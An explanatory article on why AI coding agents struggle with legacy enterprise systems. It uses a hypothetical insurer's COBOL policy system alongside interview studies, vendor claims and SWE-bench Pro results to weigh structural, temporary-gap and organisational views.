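# Why AI coding tools may not fit legacy, interconnected enterprise systems

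## Legacy production systems and the AI tools used on them

AI coding tools are programs that use a large language model to suggest, write or change software. Early ones completed a line of code while a developer typed. Newer ones, called coding agents, carry out a whole task, including editing files and running tests. But much of the software that banks, insurers and government departments rely on is old, and its parts depend on one another in ways nobody has fully documented. How well the tools work on such software depends on how its parts are connected, how companies change it, and how much of this information the tools can access.

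### What makes a system legacy

*Challenges in migrating legacy software systems to the cloud* (2020) reports that the term "legacy system" entered the computing literature in 1990 and at first meant an outdated system. The study also includes an older definition of legacy systems as large systems that "we don't know how to cope with" but that are vital to the organisation. Even web applications built with recent technology count as legacy in the study once they no longer meet the needs of the business.

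Companies often retire software that has lost its business value before it can become legacy, according to *Model-Driven Legacy System Modernization at Scale* (2026). The software they keep is costly and risky to replace. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (2026) adds that such systems grow harder to maintain as their technology ages, their documentation deteriorates and expertise declines. A legacy system is therefore software that a business still needs every day, although its technology, developers or documentation are largely out of date or gone. Even basic knowledge can be missing. In the modernisation project behind that paper, stakeholders disagreed substantially about which requirements the old system implemented.

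The UK government's *State of digital government review* (January 2025) defines legacy systems narrowly: a system qualifies if it relies on an end-of-life product, has no supplier support, cannot be updated, no longer justifies its cost or exceeds the acceptable risk. Even under this definition, survey responses put the average legacy share of central government technology at about 28%. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified the 11 federal systems most in need of modernisation. These systems are 23 to 60 years old, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025). Both of the Treasury's systems on the list use assembly language and COBOL, a business programming language from the late 1950s, and fewer and fewer people know these languages.

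Many of the widely circulated figures for how much enterprise work is maintenance come from vendors. Public audits provide firmer figures, but for spending. US federal agencies typically report spending about 80% of their IT budgets on operating and maintaining existing systems, according to GAO. The UK government review gives 70–85% for many public organisations, such as the health service in England, 67–70% for heavily regulated private industries and closer to 60% for digital leaders. These figures include running costs as well as code changes, so they do not show how much of their time developers spend on old code.

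### Greenfield and brownfield work

Greenfield work means building new software with little or no existing code to work with. These projects aren't always small. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests coding agents on greenfield projects, draws its 100 tasks from freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. Brownfield work means changing software that already exists and is in use. A two-year-old service that its original team still maintains is brownfield but not legacy.

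Brownfield systems differ from new ones mostly in what a developer has to know before writing code. Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis (2026) observe in *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* that these systems carry dependencies and past design decisions, and that the reasons for those decisions often exist only in meetings, chat logs and informal conversations. A person or agent who changes the system later has to reconstruct those reasons.

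A change also goes through several steps before it reaches users. Someone requests it, and an analyst or developer works out what it should do and which parts of the system it affects. A developer writes the code on a separate branch, a private copy of the project, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the shared code. Automated checks build the software and run its tests. The new version then goes to a test environment that imitates production, the live system that customers and staff use. After approval, it goes to production.

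*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how one engineer and four AI agents built a digital signature platform to work with existing systems at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, with AI writing much of the code. The automated pipeline required security scans, accessibility checks and tests that exercised 90% of the code. A version that met these requirements went to a pre-release environment, where a human reviewer tested performance, checked the screens and confirmed the agreed behaviour before approving it for production.

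### An insurer's policy number

A hypothetical insurer, for example, has a policy system that dates from 1987 and runs on a mainframe, a large central computer. Its programs are written in COBOL and share a copybook, a file of field definitions that the compiler copies into each program. The copybook defines the policy record as one fixed-width line with no labels or commas. Characters 1 to 8 hold the policy number, which is all digits. Characters 9 and 10 hold a product code, and the start date follows.

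Every night a batch job (a program that processes a large file unattended) reads all the policies, calculates the premiums due, updates the master file and writes extracts for other systems. It has to finish before the offices open. Three newer services, each with its own code repository and database, load those extracts. A bank that sells the insurer's policies receives a file each morning, and the insurer sends its regulator a report every quarter.

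| Component | Source of the policy number | What the component relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly batch job | The copybook | The number fills characters 1 to 8 |
| Customer portal | Nightly extract | The number has exactly eight digits; the login page rejects anything else |
| Claims service | Nightly extract | The number fits a text column eight characters wide |
| Billing service | Nightly extract | The number is a whole number; the service restores leading zeros before printing |
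| Partner bank's file feed | Fixed-width file each morning | The bank's own programs, which the insurer cannot see, cut the number out by position |
| Regulatory report | Quarterly totals from the master file | The first digit marks the class of insurance, a convention that appears in no document |

Coupling is the degree to which a change in one component forces changes in others. The batch job and the copybook are tightly coupled, and this is visible in the program's source, which includes the copybook by name. The partner's feed is coupled just as tightly to the same eight characters, but the insurer's code does not show how the bank's programs use them. The colours on the customer portal are not coupled to any other component.

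The third column of the table lists interface contracts. An interface contract is what one component relies on another to accept, return or do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The eight-digit rule on the login page is at least visible in code, but the meaning of the first digit is also a contract, and someone could break it without knowing it exists. Vilas Boas and colleagues found that most features at Itaú Unibanco touched contracts spread over more than one service, and that undocumented legacy contracts were the most frequent cause of rework.

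A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is right. For the insurer's batch job, it might be last night's file, compared line by line with the file from a new version. For the regulatory report, it might be an actuary who knows roughly what the totals should be. Benchmarks for coding agents use tests as the oracle, and a proposed change succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do (Eun 2026, *Beyond Surface Metrics*). These tests can't detect errors in behavior that nobody thought to test.

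A change to enterprise software often has to meet several conditions at once. When a bank backdates a transaction, the software may have to recalculate later amounts and still preserve earlier records. A test that checks only one of these conditions can pass while the other fails. Eun compared 2,925 issues from Apache Fineract, an open-source banking platform, with 944 benchmark tasks. Of the 520 Fineract issues that set conditions about dates or time order, 254 also set conditions about calculations, compared with 5 of 86 such benchmark tasks. The difference may partly reflect the choice of Fineract, because banking ties dates to sums of money. The comparison is also limited because a single researcher labelled the benchmark tasks.

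Blast radius is how much of the business a faulty change can damage. A fault in the insurer's portal might lock customers out of their accounts for a morning, but a fault in the batch job could put wrong premiums on every policy overnight. The extracts would then carry the errors into claims, billing and the partner bank before anyone arrived at work.

Companies limit that danger through change control, which is the set of approvals, records and timing rules that a change must satisfy before it reaches production. At the insurer, a board of managers and engineers might have to approve any change to the copybook. The board might also require a written plan for reversing the change and allow its release on only one weekend a month. Real firms had similar schedules, at least before coding agents arrived. *FCA publishes report on implementing technology change* (2021), by the law firm Morgan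 Lewis, reported that most UK financial firms changed their core systems between once a month and once a quarter. It summarised a review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator. The FCA attributed a quarter of high-severity incidents at firms to failed technology changes. Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, reported from the same review that firms with less legacy technology had a higher success rate for changes. That is a correlation, and such firms may also have been better run in other ways.

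### What the tools can see and do

Autocomplete is the most limited kind of tool. According to Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, it suggests the next lines of code in dimmed text at the cursor, and the developer accepts all or part of the suggestion or keeps typing. Newer versions also suggest edits elsewhere in the code based on recent ones. The tool does not run the program. In the insurer's batch job, it could complete a COBOL statement that copies the policy number, but the developer would still have to decide whether the statement belongs there.

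An interactive agent works with a developer, who can interrupt and redirect it. Anthropic's Claude Code can read and edit the files in a project folder, look at recent change history and run any command the developer could run from the same terminal, according to the company's *How Claude Code works*. If the insurer's developer opens it in the claims repository, it can search all the claims code. It can read the copybook only if someone has given it access to a copy or connected it to the mainframe.

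Other agents work alone after a developer assigns a task, then return a pull request. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent explores the code, makes changes and runs tests in a temporary computing environment created for each task. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* limits each task to one repository, one branch and one pull request, and each session to 59 minutes. Administrators can let the agent read beyond that repository, but it can still change only that one. Other agents don't necessarily have these limits. At Itaú Unibanco, the agent Devin could see all nine of the project's repositories when it drew up specifications.

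An agent's abilities therefore depend as much on its surroundings as on the model. In *AI-driven Software Development*, Mandl and Mandl (2026) call these surroundings the harness, which consists of the connections to code, documents and test systems, and the permissions, logs and points where a human must give approval. Depending on the harness, the same model can have access to quite different parts of the insurer's code, documents and test systems.

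### The agent's working loop

Most of what a coding agent does is run a short loop. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a minimal agent called Ark whose loop takes 18 lines of code. The program sends the model a task, a set of standing instructions and a record of the steps so far. The model returns a request for one action: list the files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, or finish. Ark carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model returns the finish action with its edits. With a small commercial model, Ark solved 8 of 10 maintenance tasks.

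Not every agent works this way. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of 13 coding agents and found that seven are built around a sequential loop of reasoning and acting. Others follow a fixed series of steps or explore several candidate changes in parallel branches. All of them still have to find the relevant code and judge a result, and on an old system each step of the loop depends on something that may be missing.

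Searching by name finds relevant code only if that code uses the name. At the insurer, a search for the policy number's name in the copybook finds the COBOL programs that use that name. It misses a program that copies the whole record and then takes the first eight characters by position, and a service that calls the policy number "policyRef". It also misses the partner bank's programs, because their code isn't available to search.

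Reading the source code helps only if it is readable and matches what runs in production. If the insurer has lost the source of one 1987 program and kept only the compiled version, the agent has no COBOL to read. The agent is also limited by its model's context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once, which is counted in word fragments called tokens. When the window fills, Claude Code summarizes the conversation, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost.

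Editing requires the least from the system, but anything the model misses when reading the code can lead to a wrong edit. Valente noticed that the model sometimes proposed changes to files it had never opened, and added a rule that it must read a file before modifying it. A mistaken edit to a file is easy to reverse. Claude Code saves a copy of the file first, but it can't undo changes to databases, deployments or other remote systems this way. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, separates low-risk reading from irreversible actions, which it says should trigger extra checks or human confirmation.

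Running the tests has the most prerequisites. The agent needs a build that compiles and starts in its environment. The insurer's claims service may well do so in a temporary cloud environment, but the batch job may need the mainframe's compiler, its scheduler and a realistic master file. The tests also have to exist and be reliable. *On The Gap Between Software Maintenance Theory and Practitioners' Approaches* (2021) reports a survey in which maintainers named missing unit, regression and integration tests among their difficulties and linked poor testability to large, badly structured systems. They also said they feared side effects because they could not tell what a change would do elsewhere.

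The last step, deciding whether to repeat or stop, depends on all the others. In an ordinary Claude Code session, the model judges when the task is complete, and the developer checks the work by hand. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* advises developers to write their manual checks down for the agent, and notes that more quantitative checks make it easier for the model to verify its own work. The insurer could write checks for the customer portal in an afternoon, since the portal only has to accept valid policy numbers and reject invalid ones. Before writing checks for the regulatory report, someone would have to find out what the leading digit means.

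## Three views of how well the tools fit

Coding agents work badly when an old system's source, tests or documentation are missing. Few people dispute this, but published arguments about whether better models will solve the problem fall roughly into three positions. On the structural view, the knowledge needed to judge whether a change is right lies outside the code, and no automatic check can replace it. On the temporary-gap view, agents are improving quickly and have most to offer on old systems. On the organisational view, a company's process for reviewing and releasing software is the constraint, so a better model alone changes little.

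### The structural view

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A change is right or wrong relative to what the organisation wants and what other systems expect, and the code records only part of that.
2. On an old system, much of the rest is in people's heads, in other organisations or lost, and whatever people did write down goes out of date.
3. Tests and other automatic checks catch only departures from something that somebody has already specified.
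4. Therefore a better model will read the code better and still be unable to tell whether a change is right. Someone who knows the business has to decide.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example needs new policy numbers, and an AI coding agent picks an unused block that begins with 7. The new numbers have eight digits, so every connected system accepts them and all the tests pass. But the first digit marks the class of insurance, so the next quarterly report puts thousands of motor policies in the wrong class.

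Writing the convention down would help only while the note stayed accurate. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), which argues that correctness depends on knowledge the code does not contain, cites research showing that comments and documentation become outdated as the software changes. It also cites a controlled evaluation of context files, the notes developers write for agents to read. The files did not generally raise the agents' success rate, and they raised running costs by about a fifth. Agents followed the instructions in the files, but general overviews of the code did not help. The paper concludes that agents need a small set of current, project-specific facts more than they need a lot of text.

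Developers learn some of those facts only by asking a colleague. A practitioner quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described asking the original developer why some code looked the way it did, and added that "the model has no way to ask". Some teams in that study set their agents to pause when they lack necessary knowledge so that a developer can find the person who has it, which works but still depends on that person.

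### An interview study of 12 companies

Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, give the most detailed account of these problems inside companies. They interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies, seven of which had more than 1,000 employees. They placed each company at one of six levels, according to the most advanced use of AI that its participants described as part of regular development work, excluding experiments.

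| Level | Name | What it means | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Individual use | Employees use AI tools that the company does not provide | 0 |
| 1 | AI assistants | The company provides assistants, including some light use of agents | 7 |
| 2 | Task agents | Agents handle specific, bounded development tasks | 4 |
| 3 | Collaborative AI | People direct agents that delegate subtasks across several phases of development | 1 |
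| 4 | System builders | Agents generate complete software from a high-level description | 0 |
| 5 | Self-optimizing AI | Agents monitor, repair and regenerate software on their own | 0 |

At the seven Level 1 companies, developers used assistants to write, debug, document and explain code, but had to supply the context again each time. Two participants said that for complex or unusual tasks, writing the code from scratch was faster than checking the assistant's version line by line.

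The Level 2 companies used agents for tasks such as writing documentation, reviewing code and analysing logs for faults. People, tests or other safeguards checked the output before it went further, and no participant reported an agent completing a whole pipeline stage alone. The one Level 3 company had a consolidated cloud platform and little legacy software. That fits the structural view, although one company isn't enough to establish that having little legacy software was why it reached Level 3. People there still had to judge whether the output had the intended meaning.

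Four barriers recurred across the companies:

- **Context management.** A model can take in only so much text, and the relevant information is scattered across code, requirements, architecture documents and regulations that different groups maintain.
- **Performance on proprietary content.** Models do worse on internal languages, packages, hardware tools and protocols that rarely appear in their training data.
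- **Non-determinism and qualification.** The same request can produce different results, so a company cannot easily set bounds on how the tool will behave. Tests can't establish that the code does what people intended.
- **Data confidentiality.** Some information cannot leave the company, which often means using a smaller local model that is less capable.

These barriers can keep a working system out of use. One safety-regulated company built an experimental group of agents that broke malfunction scenarios into parts, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements. Safety work required documented limits on the tool's behaviour, which the company could not provide because the system's output varied. Another company, which used its own programming languages and hardware, put code-review agents into regular use. They reportedly cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours,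 but the company had to do substantial maintenance to keep the agents' store of internal documentation up to date as the code changed.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues reduce all this to two problems. The first, which they call "information asymmetry", is that the agent lacks some of the context that determines whether its output is appropriate, because the organisation has no accessible, current and relevant record of what it knows. A larger context window would not create that record. One participant thought it unfair to compare agents with developers because "the agents do not have all the information".

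"Qualification absence" is the lack of an automated way to establish, at scale, that an output satisfies the intended task when running it, testing it or applying fixed rules cannot determine this. At these companies, people make that judgement. Solving only this problem or only the problem of missing information would not be enough. An automatic check needs the missing information to judge against, and an agent with all the information still needs a way to show that its result is acceptable.

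The study describes the problem well but does not show that it is permanent. The researchers relied on what participants told them and recruited through professional networks that favoured people already familiar with AI. They also think better mechanisms could narrow the gap.

### Technical debt in brownfield code

A change can also be correct today but make the system harder to change later. Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025) make this argument in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* in terms of technical debt, the future work a team creates by taking shortcuts now. The principal is the work of fixing the code, and the interest is the extra time every later change takes until somebody does. They drew on the trade press, their own economic modelling, and interviews with developers, lead engineers and chief information officers in industries including insurance and defence.

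They argue that AI tools let developers add code quickly, and that code written without regard for how a system already does things tends to duplicate existing functions and create new dependencies. Old systems already have hidden debt, and the new code gets tangled up with it. Later changes then take longer and cause more emergencies, which leave less time for cleaning up. At the insurer, an agent working on the claims service might write its own eight-digit check when the portal already has one. The check would work, but somebody would have to find and update one more rule the next time the format changed.

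In Anderson and colleagues' economic modelling, performance improves briefly, but technical debt then outweighs the improvement unless the company makes managing debt part of everyday work. They also cite GitClear, a code-analytics company, which found eight times as many duplicated blocks of code over 2020–2024 and twice as much churn (code that developers soon rewrite or remove). Google's DORA research team linked greater AI use with less stable delivery. Anderson and colleagues report neither finding separately for old and new systems. The claim that brownfield work makes the problem worse therefore rests mainly on the interviews and the reasoning about dependencies.

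They therefore consider rapid prototyping on a greenfield project relatively safe, because the team will probably rewrite the early code anyway. They advise that it may be best not to deploy AI-generated code at all when inexperienced developers work on a brownfield system.

Part of Anderson and colleagues' argument is now out of date. One engineer told them that AI "can't see what your code base is like", but agents that search whole repositories are now common. Anderson and colleagues allowed for this in August 2025, writing that future models might analyse entire codebases and that AI might become an important way to reduce technical debt. Their argument is now strongest where a system's conventions are not visible in the repository.

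### The mainframe as part of the problem

*Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026) argues that the missing knowledge is in the platform. Thomas is a senior executive at IBM, which sells mainframes. A COBOL program on a mainframe depends on other software for transactions, storage, security and recovery, and little of that appears in the program's source code. If the insurer translated its batch job into Java, someone would still have to redesign the data storage, replace the software that runs the job and make sure that a failure halfway through the night did not corrupt the master file. The argument is weaker for the roughly 40% of COBOL that, by Thomas's estimate, runs on Windows, Linux and other systems outside the mainframe.

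The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in June that more than 70% of mainframe exit projects started in 2026 would fail to deliver their intended benefits, because companies overestimate generative AI tools. Its analyst Alessandro Galimberti thinks many mainframe customers would do better to use AI to modernise their software on the mainframe. The announcement gives no failure rate for earlier projects, so readers cannot tell from it whether AI has made failure more or less likely.

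### The temporary-gap view

The opposing case is mostly about cost. Understanding an old system has been the most expensive part of changing it, and the specialists who can do it are retiring. Agents read code much faster than people do, and they can check a new version against the old one, which is still running. Since each generation of models does this better than the last, agents should save the most money on old systems, which have a lot of code and few people left who can read it.

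Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) argues that the company's own product, Claude Code, can help modernise legacy systems. It says the agent can trace data through files, databases and shared state, including links that static analysis (automated examination of code without running it) misses. The post claims that this help lets teams modernise a COBOL codebase "in quarters instead of years". The teams' own engineers remain responsible for regulatory requirements, business priorities and decisions about risk.

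The post also contains a direct reply to the structural view. According to the post, the institutional knowledge behind these systems now exists only in the code. If the original developers have left and the documentation is wrong, a human developer has nobody to ask either, and the code is the best record anyone has.

Even sceptics accept that agents speed up reading code. Thomas reports that an IBM assistant helped the National Organization for Social Insurance find superfluous COBOL code in about 30 minutes instead of about eight hours. The consultancy Thoughtworks gave this use of AI its "Adopt" rating in *Using GenAI to understand legacy codebases* (2025), citing clear evidence that it helps people understand large systems faster.

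Thoughtworks' *Claude Code and COBOL modernization*, a reply to Anthropic's post, argues that the difficulty with COBOL is mostly the amount of code, since the language was designed to be readable. Models cannot reliably take in tens of millions of lines at once, so teams split the code into pieces, have the model summarise each one, and combine the summaries with the output of conventional analysis tools. Thoughtworks rates Claude Code as exceptional on time and cost, but weaker on correctness and on giving the same answer twice.

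A tool that reads code quickly can still make a wrong change, so people who hold the temporary-gap view rely on the old system to check the work. Anthropic's guide, based on moving its own recent software between languages, uses the old code as the specification and the existing tests to check the new code. If there are no usable tests, an agent can build some by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. *Moving Mountains*, by Stein, describes a similar approach at the software company ServiceTitan, which splits a migration into standard tasks and runs strict automatic checks on each one.

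Running software can also reveal facts that nobody wrote down. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) calls a short program that does this a probe. An agent runs the probe, observes the result and writes what it learned into permanent code. In 29,260 recorded agent sessions, about one line of code in four belonged to a probe. An agent at the insurer could change the first digit of some test policies, run the regulatory report and see which totals moved. It would learn that the digit affects the totals, but not which class the regulator expects a 7 to mean.

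*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), by the same researcher, goes further and argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. It presents no new experiment but cites results such as those on SWE-bench, a test built from real problems in open-source Python projects, where the best success rate rose from under 2% to over 70% in roughly two years. People would still approve high-risk changes, regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable, and changes that depend on requirements no agent can see. Much of an insurer's core system would probably fall under those exceptions.

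More recent results show progress on old languages too. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, reports that OpenAI's newest models handle COBOL and Fortran substantially better, but warns that the real test is preserving business logic and exact arithmetic. Ahmed and Galib (2026), in *AgentModernize*, built a four-agent system to preserve business rules when translating code. They found that the system helped less as the underlying model improved, and that stronger models did better with a single prompt. Some companies are already planning on this basis. Cisco intends to replace nearly all of its legacy code within two years, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026).

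### The organisational view

Customers don't benefit from a correct change until the company releases it. Suppose a copybook change at the insurer takes 30 working days from request to release, and a developer spends three of them writing code. An agent that writes the code in an hour saves about a tenth of the total time. If the change board allows releases on only one weekend a month, the release date may not move.

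Agents also produce more changes, and each one needs review. Monperrus expects the review queue to become the main limit on delivery at companies that adopt AI coding and keep mandatory human review. That is a central premise of the organisational view, although Monperrus concludes that companies should drop the requirement. Only the company can decide to drop it, however good the model is. All the Level 2 companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied required a person to verify the output, and one safety-regulated company required two people for each code review.

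Thoughtworks calls modernisation "a delivery challenge". Besides writing code, a company has to move its data, keep the old and new systems synchronised, perhaps run both for a while and then switch over. It also has to settle priorities among managers who have different interests and whose reasons may not be documented. Thoughtworks' chief technology officer, Rachel Laycock, argued in April that the current turning point has more to do with technique than technology, according to TechIntelPro's *Thoughtworks Technology Radar Vol 34 Highlights AI’s Impact on Engineering Practices*. In the accompanying announcement, *As AI Accelerates Software Complexity* (2026), Thoughtworks warns of "cognitive debt", a widening gap between the code AI generates and people's understanding of it. Thoughtworks sells help with these problems, so it has a commercial interest in presenting them as important.

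AI vendors make some of the same points. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* states that agents can finish modernisations in months, but that change management still determines the pace. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) reports that the setup around the model affects performance more than the model alone. In the rollouts that spread fastest, a small team, or sometimes one person, prepared the tools before most developers got access. A vendor has a reason to blame weak results on a customer's setup, but this claim also limits what the vendor can promise from its next model.

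*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) offers some quantitative support. It found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to resolve. Variation between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). The repositories were all public, however. They also differ in their code as well as in their reviewers and rules, so the structural view could explain part of the result.

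The organisational view is compatible with optimism about the tools themselves, since a company with good automated tests and frequent releases could gain a great deal from a model that does little for the insurer.

### Where the views part

The people quoted above rarely make predictions for specific questions. The predictions in this table follow from their premises.

| Question | Structural view | Temporary-gap view | Organisational view |
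|---|---|---|---|
| Can agents obtain undocumented knowledge? | Only what people record for them, and the record goes stale | Mostly, by reading and running the old system | Yes, where a company pays people to record knowledge and keep it current |
| Can agents change several dependent services together? | They keep failing at contracts that the visible code does not show | Success rises with each model once agents can see all the code | It depends on whether the teams that own the services share access and coordinate releases |
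| Can a company show that rewritten code keeps the old behaviour? | Comparisons miss rare cases and unstated rules, so an expert must decide | Running both versions on the same inputs settles nearly all cases | Often, but data migration and approval still determine when it can switch over |
| What happens in production? | Faults and technical debt build up in old systems even when tests pass | Failure rates fall as models and automated review improve | Failure rates depend on testing, gradual release and the ability to reverse a change |
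| What does a better model change if the process stays the same? | Little, where a task needs outside knowledge | Delivery becomes much faster | Little, because work waits at review and release |
| Do gains on new code carry over to old code? | They shrink and stay smaller | The difference closes and may reverse | Developers code faster on both, but the company gains only if it changes its process |

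The same work on undocumented knowledge can support opposite conclusions about how well the tools fit. *PRAXIS* (2026) calls tacit knowledge the fundamental bottleneck for coding agents in specialised fields, but it also reports a method for extracting that knowledge, with results that improve steadily as the agent practises. The software company SAP already runs a shared memory that collects lessons from coding work, with contributors' approval, and supplies them to later agents. Dhanyamraju and Raghav (2026), in *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents*, describe the system but are still evaluating its effect on coding tasks.

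The structural and organisational views are hard to tell apart at a company where little has changed, since both predict modest gains and a person approving each important change. A company could separate them by speeding up its reviews and releases while keeping the same model, and a large improvement would favour the organisational view. To test the temporary-gap view, it could switch to a better model while keeping the process and available information fixed. It would need to measure correct changes as well as delivery time.

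Two public tests are already under way. After Anthropic's COBOL post, Thoughtworks suggested watching how many more mainframes companies replaced over the following six to 12 months. Gartner's forecast will take longer to check because companies began the projects it covers only this year and the announcement does not define "intended benefit".

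## Whether the tools can reach the knowledge a system depends on

A coding agent can lack a fact about an old system for four reasons. The system may have more code than the model can read at once. The fact may never have been written down, or its documentation may be out of date. The code may use a language or library that was rare in the model's training data. Confidentiality rules may prevent the best models from being used on the code, as they did at some companies in the interview study.

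| Cause | Example at the insurer | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too much code | The mainframe programs and the three services do not fit in one context window | A larger window or better search |
| Unwritten or outdated knowledge | No document explains the first digit of the policy number | Someone who knows, or an experiment on the running system |
| Rare languages and libraries | The batch job calls in-house routines that appear in no public code | Training on such code, or examples of it in the window |
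| Confidentiality | Company rules forbid sending mainframe code to an outside firm | A good model that the insurer can run itself |

A larger context window solves only the first problem.

### More code than fits in the window

If each line of code averages ten tokens, a system with a million lines comes to ten million tokens, ten times the size of a one-million-token context window. The real average depends on the language and the model. Morph, a company that sells coding models and tools, notes that Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.7 can split the same text into up to 35% more tokens than earlier ones. If ten tokens a line was right for the earlier models, the same system could now take up 13.5 million.

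A single real-world COBOL program can be large. Espinasse, Khelladi and Acher (2026), in *Spec2COBOLRot*, measured 14 payroll programs from one legacy application, supplied by the IT services company Sopra Steria. The programs average 8,957 lines, excluding comments and blank lines. At ten tokens a line, the largest (28,387 lines) would fill more than a quarter of a one-million-token context window, and all 14 together would not fit.

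If a company split the million-line system into ten parts and had the model read them one at a time, the model would never process a rule in one part together with the code in another part that relies on it. The company could instead cut the system into 20 half-window pieces and have the model read all 190 pairs, which would put every pair of passages in the same window at least once. At $10 per million input tokens, the price Morph lists for Claude Fable 5.1, that would cost about $1,900, ignoring the room needed for instructions and answers. An insurer could afford that for a large migration, but not for every small change. The model could also still miss the connection between two passages in the same window.

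### Search, dependency graphs and instruction files

Agents read only a small part of a large system, so they have to choose that part well. Retrieval means searching code and documents for the parts to give the model. An agent can search for exact words, as a developer would. A tool can also index the code in advance by cutting it into pieces and converting each piece into a list of numbers, so that pieces about similar things get similar numbers. It then fetches the pieces whose numbers are closest to those for the task description.

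Suppose someone asks an agent at the insurer to allow letters in policy numbers. Either kind of search should find the login page's eight-digit rule. But if the program behind the regulatory report just takes the first character of each record and looks it up in a table, both searches will probably miss it, because nothing in that code resembles the request.

Cutting code into pieces also works badly on some old programs. A GOTO statement makes a program jump to another place in its code, and the largest of the payroll programs contains 1,678 of them, so a piece that looks complete may depend on something the program did thousands of lines earlier. The programs also contain plenty of irrelevant material. By Espinasse and colleagues' measure, the processing code in an average program never refers to about two-thirds of its declared variables.

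A dependency graph is a map of which programs call each other and which files and fields they share. A tool usually builds it by analysing the source code. The agent can then go from the insurer's copybook to every program that includes it, whatever those programs call the policy number. But the graph covers only the links that the tool can detect. A COBOL program can call another program whose name it reads from a data field, so the source code alone may not show which program runs next. The partner bank's programs are missing from the graph. In a tightly coupled system, following every link from the copybook may bring back most of the code, which again is too much to fit in the window.

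Many agents start each session by loading instructions from the context files described earlier. A developer could add a line explaining what the first digit of the policy number means. This takes the least work of the three remedies and is the only one that can supply a fact missing from the code. But somebody has to know the fact and keep the note current, and an outdated note can mislead both people and agents, as an internal wiki did at Amazon.

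Agents are getting better at understanding the code they do find. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, runs a test called *SWE Atlas* in which agents answer questions about how a codebase works. The best score on the Scale Labs leaderboard rose from 45% in May 2026 to 63% in October.

### Fifteen old codebases

An agent can have access to every file and still not use what they contain. In *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*, Constantin (2026) reported that DesignVerse, an AI startup in Bucharest, tested this on 15 private codebases in banking, aviation, defence, software services and consultancy. The systems date back 15 to 20 years, and each has more than a million lines of code, mostly in Ada, C++ or COBOL.

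DesignVerse tested two widely used but unnamed coding agents. Both had full access to the repositories but no custom rules or extra information about the company. An agent failed a task if it invented an interface or library, or picked a public one when the company had its own. The two agents used the company's own components 55% to 59% of the time, compared with 92% for DesignVerse's system. On repeated tasks, the agents gave the same answer 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 97% for DesignVerse's system.

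DesignVerse sells the system behind the 92% result, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of added context. The system retrieved relevant code and business documents before each call to the model, but it also ran on a different model, which could account for part of the result. Andrei Manolache, the company's chief executive, told Constantin that this was not a comparison of one model with and without context. A team could also list its internal libraries in an instruction file, which might narrow the gap with little effort. Manolache said most teams use agents without such additions.

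The result for the ordinary agents is more useful because it doesn't depend on how good DesignVerse's product is. Even with full access to the code, agents working on these systems ignored the company's own components in more than four tasks out of ten. The result doesn't show how much of the code failed to work. Code that duplicates an internal component may work and still add the kind of debt Anderson and colleagues warned about. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) describes a similar trend more generally, with code duplication up 81% and reuse down 70%.

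### Public and private code in SWE-bench Pro

Scale's benchmark SWE-bench Pro allows a comparison between public code and code that models are unlikely to have seen. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built 1,865 tasks from the change histories of 41 repositories. In each task, the agent gets the code as it stood before a past bug fix or feature addition, and its solution counts as correct if it passes the tests. The reference solutions average 107 lines across four files.

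The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories. Another 276 tasks come from 18 private codebases that Scale obtained from early-stage startups. Scale keeps the remaining 858 in reserve to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public set.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. The 2025 rows are from Deng and colleagues. For the 2026 rows, the public scores are from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, and the private scores are from Morph's copy of Scale's private leaderboard, which Morph read in September.

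| Model | Year | Public set | Private set | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 2025 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 2025 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high reasoning setting) | 2026 | 59.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 |
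| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0 | 44.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 4.8 |

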